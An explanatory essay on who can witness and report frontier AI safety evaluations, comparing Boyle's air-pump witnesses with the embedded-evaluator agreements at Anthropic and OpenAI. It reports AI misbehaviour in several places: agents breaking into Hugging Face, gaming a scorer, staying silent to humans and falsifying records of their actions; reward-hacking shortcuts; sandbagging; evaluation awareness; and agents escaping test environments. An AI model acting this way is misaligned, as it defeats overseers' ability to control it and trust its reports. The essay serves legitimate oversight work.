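# Independent witnesses and public communication in frontier AI safety testing

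## What happens in an AI safety test and who might watch it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, test them for dangerous abilities before release. These tests, called evaluations, can measure what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. The company usually runs most of the evaluations itself and reports them in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test the company's models or review its safety claims, run some of the rest. The public learns about the tests from the resulting reports, and the company can redact (remove passages from) some of these before publication.

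Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 dated September 1, 2026. It concluded that the model could not stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Outside scientists took part in some of the tests behind that conclusion, and outside firms helped build others. But Anthropic does not mention anyone who attended on the public's behalf and was free to describe what happened, so readers have to rely on the company's word that the tests took place as described.

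One possible remedy is a lay witness, a person with no technical role in a test who watches it and may tell the public what happened. Such a witness would be more useful the more there is to see.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with the choice of a threat. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of a known type. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new types. For hacking, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's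 *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic review of all its models, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the last edition. A witness in the test room could read a threshold's definition but would not see the debate over where to set it, which would have happened elsewhere.

Staff and contractors then design tasks to represent the threat, since nobody can test the threat itself. For Mythos 5.1, these included red teaming, in which people tried to plan an attack with the model's help, and a 16-hour exercise in which five biologists, working with specialists in language models, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Other tests were automated, including an RNA design problem that 57 human participants had also attempted. A witness could watch any of these tasks without learning how well it represents the real threat. Anthropic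 plans to drop one test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, because a good score may be weak evidence that the designs would work biologically.

Someone also has to choose which version of the model to test. Developers save many snapshots during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which refuses less and so reveals more of what the model can do. The red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, while the automated CB-2 tests ran on the final model. Anthropic's account is muddled, because a summary earlier in the card seems to indicate that all of these evaluations used the final snapshot. A witness who wrote down the model name on each screen could help clear up this kind of confusion, but could not tell whether the name matched the model being tested.

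The model then attempts the tasks, often many times because its answers vary. It works within a computation budget and inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and second tries. Both can change the result a good deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the largest budget. A witness can note the budget, count the attempts and notice when someone restarts a run, but only for the runs they attend. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists protection against cherry-picked high scores among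 the benefits of giving outsiders stable access. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company that wanted to hide them would have reason to pick the low scores instead.

Some tests are scored mechanically. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. In other tests, expert red teamers gave their opinion of the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. A witness who couldn't tell which chemist was right could still have watched them record their ratings and told the public how far apart the ratings were.

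After the tests, the company decides what the scores mean, and a witness would have less to observe at this stage. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because it had few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and a weak sense of its own accuracy, and because it made mistakes that took expertise to catch. The company gives no formula for getting from the scores to that judgement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed when Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next model, but asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) what higher number would have changed it. By contrast, after looking at test results and expert assessments of hacking capabilities, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that they were Critical. A witness allowed into a meeting where a company makes such a judgement could report who attended and whether anyone dissented, but could not tell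 whether the dissent was justified.

Managers then decide on release. Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, and offered the same model with stricter safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1, for general use. A witness would probably see none of this unless the company opened its management meetings, and even then might miss decisions managers had made beforehand.

Once the developer publishes its report, a witness can compare it with their notes and may find errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections made two days after its release, including to charts with the wrong model's name and a wrong setting for one test. These were slips, and none concerned a weapons threshold, but an attentive layperson could have caught them. The witness would not, however, see a sentence that someone cut from a draft.

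### Who could be in the room

The people who might attend an evaluation differ in what they may see, what they understand, whom they answer to and whom they tell.

| Role | Access | Skill | Duty | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | The model, raw results and internal discussion, as the job requires | Technical | To the employer, within the law | Managers, and the public through the system card |
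| Third-party evaluator | What the developer agrees to give, often for a short time | Technical | To its contract and its own standards | The developer, and often the public |
| Auditor | Confidential records, systems and staff interviews | Technical, with training in checking claims | To test the company's claims against a standard | Boards, sometimes regulators, and the public in summary |
| Government tester | What law or agreement provides | Technical, sometimes with secret knowledge of threats | To the government | Officials, and the public in part |
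| Journalist | What the host shows and what sources pass on | Questioning and explaining | To readers and editors | The public |
| Public representative | What the host or the law allows | Knowledge of the people represented | To those who elected or appointed them | Those same people |
| Lay witness | The room, and any records the host opens | Careful observation | To describe truthfully what took place | The public |

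These roles can overlap. A journalist or councillor who sits in on an evaluation is a lay witness during it, but still has the duties of their usual job.

Technical outsiders often have limited access to the models they test. According to Charnock and colleagues, many can only send a model questions and read its answers, and two of them, the UK institute and the testing group Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with some of the access that employees have, can see more, and auditors would see more still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, the top two of which it describes as not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. A lay witness, with less access and training than these specialists,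 therefore cannot rule it out either.

### What a witness can establish

People might want a witness to confirm that the procedure took place as the company describes it. A layperson can do this fairly well, because the work takes attention and honesty more than expertise. With a plain-language plan of the test, they can check that it happened on the stated day, that the scorers used the stated scale and that nobody changed the questions halfway through. However, they have to rely on staff to tell them what the computers are doing.

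It is harder to confirm that the report leaves out nothing material. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders with only public information can seldom tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. A witness who saw the result can tell, but only for the sessions they attended, and it may take an expert to know which omissions matter. Companies can also include a result but play it down. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, found declines in safety that Anthropic had disclosed beneath a reassuring headline. A witness checking the card for missing results would not have flagged these declines, because the card included them.

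Then there is validity, meaning whether the test measured what it was supposed to measure. On this a lay witness can say hardly anything. In its playbook OpenAI lists five hazards:

- The model finds a shortcut that earns the score without doing the work (reward hacking).
- It refuses a task that it could have done.
- It has already seen the answers, or can look them up (contamination).
- The task is broken, so that a correct answer fails.
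- The model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging).

The evaluation group METR ran into the shortcut problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and its first estimate was about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out the successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A lay witness to the original runs would have truthfully reported that the model succeeded, and the public would have been left with a figure about twice as high as the corrected one.

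Some hazards are invisible to someone watching a test. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model had taken a situation for a test and let that affect a choice, and found them in 43% of the transcripts from one behavioural audit. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. An observer could not estimate the effect by watching the screen.

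### Boyle's witnesses

Experimenters have faced this problem before. In the late 1650s, the natural philosopher Robert Boyle began to study air with a pump that could empty a glass vessel. The pump was expensive and hard to work, and Europe had only a handful in the decade after its invention, so few people could check his results themselves. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) recounts how Boyle responded by having more people witness his experiments. He compared them to witnesses in a murder trial, where one witness was not enough to convict but two equally credible witnesses could be. He and his colleagues ran trials in the public rooms of the Royal Society, the new scientific academy in London, and his collaborator Robert Hooke drew up rules for a register that those present would sign. Boyle printed the witnesses' names for important experiments.

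Boyle's precedent supports lay witnesses less than it first appears to. For his most important trial, he named Wallis, Ward and Wren as witnesses, all professors of mathematics. He expected witnesses to know the subject and report faithfully, and the custom of the time gave an Oxford professor's testimony more weight than an Oxfordshire peasant's. A lay witness at an AI evaluation can report faithfully but has only a little of the relevant knowledge.

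Boyle also hoped that readers would build pumps and repeat his experiments, but hardly any managed to. In Shapin's account, "virtual witnessing" worked better. This meant writing a report so detailed that readers could picture the experiment and judge it without having been there. Boyle wrote at great length, paid for realistic engravings of the actual pump, and described the trials that failed, which suggested that he was probably not hiding failures. Shapin developed the idea with Simon Schaffer in their book on the air pump. In its chapter *Seeing and Believing*, they argue that an experience became a matter of fact only when it could extend from one person to many. Shapin cautions that no report can include every circumstance, so the author always selects.

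A system card is an attempt at virtual witnessing. Anthropic prints its rating scales, its thresholds and the chemist's 0, much as Boyle reported that his pump leaked. Readers still cannot repeat much of the testing. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the Mythos 5 card, because they depended on in-house methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the company does not offer to customers. Boyle's readers could not repeat much of his work either, but he told them who his witnesses were. Anthropic names some partner organisations for Mythos 5.1 but not the experts who rated the model's help with weapons, though there may be good security reasons for that.

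### Trust, trustworthiness and accountability

Supporters of lay witnesses hope that they would raise trust, make companies more accountable, or both. Trust differs from trustworthiness, which is whether a person or organization deserves to be trusted. People may be suspicious of a careful company but not of a careless one with good publicity. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

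In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) come close to assuming that openness improves all of these together. They advise the state to "trust but verify" and expect greater transparency to advance both accountability and public trust, although they want third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections as well as published information.

The philosopher O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC lectures, disputes the link between transparency and trust. She observed that Britain had spent two decades adding audits, targets and published data, while people reported more mistrust. She argues that publication removes secrecy, but deception is what destroys trust. Publishing more material than readers can sort does little to expose lies, and it can encourage evasion, because people who know that everything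 they write will become public "may massage the truth". In her view, it helps more if readers can trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some checks on it.

Her evidence is weaker than her reasoning. Her evidence of mistrust comes from opinion polls, and she is sceptical of them herself, remarking that people who say they mistrust hospital consultants still want their operations. If the polls cannot show that trust fell, they also cannot show that transparency failed to raise it. Research on election observers is a better source of measured effects. Her point about checking still seems right, and it favours a lay witness over a longer system card, because the public can go back to a named person with questions. Her point about evasion is a reason against having a witness, since staff may talk less freely about their worries with a stranger in the room.

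Accountability requires more than a witness can provide. O'Neill says that those called to account should answer to people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence". A lay witness may have the time but lacks the experience. They also cannot delay a release or fine anyone, so what they saw would have to reach a regulator, court or legislature that can.

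## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, argues that most third-party evaluators test models remotely and so can miss risks that arise from how a company runs its own systems. For example, an outsider who can only question a model cannot tell whether staff would notice if an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) got around the company's controls. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The terms of these agreements suggest how much access a lay witness could hope for, since a company is unlikely to show a journalist more than it shows a specialist.

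### From promises to agreements

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did (quoted by the blogger Gyges, 2026, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study the training process as well as the finished models. METR had already run a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March, which Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

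The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his own promise that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He had reason to offer reassurance because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

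On September 18, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. This investment is meant to build up the field of embedded evaluation and is not a fee for evaluating Claude.

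METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, put the team at six people and reported that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Under the previous terms, Anthropic had the right to block a review altogether, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it removed nothing from theirs. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, and in November it redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on.

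Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could meet it by hiring an auditor for a week and showing them very little.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention what Altman had promised in September.

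### What each evaluator does at OpenAI

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against the people who build them. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They plan to test four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert the controls on them.
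- Determined testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

If OpenAI could not detect that reasoning, a clean record from internal use would mean little. For the first stage, OpenAI offered Apollo access to selected models and training snapshots, including unreleased ones, training data and monitoring systems, as well as conversations with researchers.

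METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. METR can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts of the model's work and the records of OpenAI's monitors. It decides what to search for, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

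Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use, and can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

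Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because much of the case for embedding evaluators rests on what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes that case, warning that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise inside a company long before the public can use the model. Transluce will give its full findings, including those on internal models, to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will read them.

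Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may be useful, but a team that reports mainly to the developer does little to inform anyone else.

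### Talking to employees

Evaluators often learn where to look by talking to staff. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to people not on the approved list.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources it offers, but says that access depends on what each evaluation needs, so both accounts could be true. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack. Interviews are a poor substitute because employees decide what to tell an outsider, whereas old messages would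 show what they were worried about before any outsider asked.

Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo would have to find a gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. There is a reasonable case for this, since engineers can misremember or know only part of what happened, and an attestation gives the public a party to hold responsible if the statement is false. But asking for an attestation also tells OpenAI that somebody has talked. With a short list of approved employees, managers might easily guess who it was. An employee who expects that may keep quiet, and the right to report a refusal doesn't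 help if Apollo never hears the story.

### How the terms compare with outside proposals

Two sets of proposals from September 2026 offer something to measure these agreements against. More than 100 people, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18. They asked for at least five things:

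- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not make payment depend on the findings.
- **Variety.** The company embeds several organisations with deep technical expertise in different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can talk to the board without a filter. Redaction is time-limited and protects only a few critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
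- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators can reach unflattering conclusions without fear of a lawsuit or of losing their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators get what the company's own highly privileged employees get for similar work, including candid one-on-one conversations.

OpenAI does fairly well on variety, with four organisations working on different problems. Its record on transparency is mixed. Transluce has editorial control and can tell the public which requests OpenAI turned down, and Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information". This category is far broader than the letter's list, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

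The access OpenAI provides plainly falls short, and Transluce acknowledges that it is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months earlier, so he knew what he was giving up. He may well have been right to accept, because Transluce would otherwise have had no embedded access, and it hopes for a deeper assessment in early 2027. But a company that sees evaluators accept less than their stated minimum may have less reason to offer more.

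The GovAI paper covers many of the same issues but presents them as design choices. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote the paper and also signed the letter, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common. Charnock and colleagues pose seven questions, and OpenAI's terms are more cautious on most of them than the paper recommends.

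| Question | GovAI recommendation | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the controls on those agents, and model alignment | Alignment and safeguards, in selected models and training runs |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees who do similar work | From selected systems and documents, with limits on conversations and no internal Slack |
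| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| When do they come? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | At times agreed with OpenAI |
| What terms apply? | Terms agreed in advance, with a reason for any refusal of access | Terms agreed in advance, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, with redactions |
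| Where do they take concerns? | To a senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually to government | For Transluce, to OpenAI's executives and then the Safety and Security Committee |

The difference in duration may matter most. An evaluator who stays can find a weakness, watch the company fix it and test the fix on the next model, while one who leaves after six weeks can only describe the weakness and trust the company to fix it. Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap.

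### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

Many safety researchers say that OpenAI has retreated. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI was quietly walking it back. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

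OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Anthropic had also noted the lack of standards in September, and no regulator or professional body has settled what embedded evaluators should see. But the AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a more general standard for outside evaluations, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

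The lack of an industry standard does not explain the gap between the promise and the terms, because Altman set a standard himself when he compared evaluators to employees. An employee whose job was to assess a model's risks could presumably read messages about it and talk to the people who trained it without asking first, even if, as OpenAI could fairly point out, not all employees see everything.

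The dispute had escalated by December 4, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo was accusing OpenAI of narrowing the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale feared Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI now interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

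The published plans support Apollo's reading, since they mention several models and cover testing and internal use as well as training. But they also left OpenAI room to choose, because it had offered only "selected" models and "relevant" data. If Meinke is right, Apollo could hardly say whether models have misbehaved during internal use. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". That right has already proved useful, since the public heard about the problem within three weeks of the announcement.

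### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds, but neither exists yet. If several companies paid into a common pool, none of them could easily punish an evaluator for a harsh report by ending its contract.

The difficulty with Accenture goes beyond direct payment. The firm is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt sales of services that Accenture itself sells. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture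 had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI only days earlier. That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also means the firm is evaluating one business partner while working with that partner's main rival.

This arrangement appears to fail the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. It also seems to conflict with the standard Anthropic published a month after choosing Accenture, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, so perhaps it meets that standard if "depend" is read narrowly.

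The evaluators' ties to OpenAI are different. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, which probably helps Apollo understand the company's systems but may also make it reluctant to damage a good relationship. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but OpenAI is not an ordinary client because it might make another offer.

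Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

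Friendship does not seem to have kept METR silent. Its November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed many people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. But Amodei had been arguing publicly that AI development should slow down, so he may not have minded the alarm. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, even if it cannot veto METR's reports in the meantime.

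In each of these cases, the developer chose its own evaluator. None of the evaluators can force the company to hand over a document or delay a release. They depend on what the company has agreed to give them, though they may be able to embarrass it by describing what it withheld.

### What the law requires, and whether a layperson has a place

Existing law does not require companies to embed outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues quote the two main provisions on outside evaluation. One, in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, requires companies that sign to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Companies could meet this requirement with the older kind of test, in which an outsider questions the model remotely.

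Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also hire a third party every year for an independent audit of whether they have complied with that section of the law. The audit checks the company's conduct and need not include new tests of any model, so an auditor could find that a company had met all its legal duties without forming a view on whether its models were safe.

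In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. He lists them among five principles for future legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of AI development. Such a law could meet Gyges's objection about authority if it gave evaluators a right to work inside the company that the company could not withdraw.

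None of these agreements, laws or proposals reserves a place for a non-technical observer, and most favor specialists. The European code calls for qualified evaluators, the open letter for "deep relevant technical expertise", and Anthropic for people who understand how evaluations go wrong. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators who report their conclusions. These specialists are meant to examine it on the public's behalf, but the public has no say in choosing them.

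A layperson could follow several of the relevant disputes, since recording that OpenAI refused a request for data, that a manager sat in on an interview, or that a team lost a week waiting for a password takes no technical training. The evaluators can already report some of this, so a lay witness would mostly add a second account from someone who does not need the company's goodwill for the next project. But the witness would probably work under the same restrictions. Under Apollo's rule on conversations, a witness who heard an engineer admit to a fault could not tell the public without OpenAI's attestation or independent proof, which a layperson could seldom find alone.

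## What outside investigators were allowed to publish

An evaluator's access does little for the public unless the evaluator can report what they found. METR has finished reviews at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it usually explains what the company let it see and whether the company cut anything important. Its reports therefore give some idea of how much evidence never reaches the public.

### Six days at OpenAI

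In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, went to OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They returned twice in August at OpenAI's invitation, spending six days there in all. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

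The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. That period excluded related behaviour during training, which went back to May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after July 13. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned fixes would help, although many members of the public would probably have asked about these first.

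OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw chains of thought. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not query the model behind most of the attack, so they could not test how it would act in other circumstances. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

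The return visits gave the investigators much more complete evidence. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A layperson could have followed this check and told the public that it took place. The check had limits, because the investigators mostly had to take OpenAI's word that it had not removed anything from the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had.

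### Leaving the reading to AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could. One agent had missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

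METR already knew about this weakness. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had found that AI agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and that on hard tasks they often broke rules and acted deceptively. In this case, GPT-5.6 Sol was also helping to investigate an attack in which it had made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

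METR defends the choice by saying the work would otherwise have been impossible in the time available, which seems right. But METR also thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The short visits therefore left the public with a somewhat less accurate and less detailed account.

### What the public learned about the attack

According to the investigators, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. Agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task. Only three to six appear to have considered alerting a human, and none did. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made small falsifications to the record of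 their own actions.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI would have disclosed on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91 pages, but OpenAI had drawn partly on METR's work. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication or check its claims. METR's long passages about what it could not check and where its own analysis might be wrong are probably the parts a company would be least likely to write.

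OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

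OpenAI also commented on drafts of the report, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. These changes are not marked in the text, although paraphrases can be marked with curly brackets. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried that its report might discourage them from calling in investigators again. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

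METR wants much more access after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries, run the models involved and analyse the training data. It has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. For now, unlike an official air accident investigator, METR has to ask the company for permission.

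### Reading Anthropic's private reports

At Anthropic, METR has mostly reviewed the company's arguments that its models are safe. Anthropic can cut passages from its risk reports before publishing them. METR often reads a fuller version and can then tell the public whether the published one gives a fair picture.

The series started with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare them. It conceded at the time that its methods would not work against a company trying to game the review.

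In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. In May, however, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, wording and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

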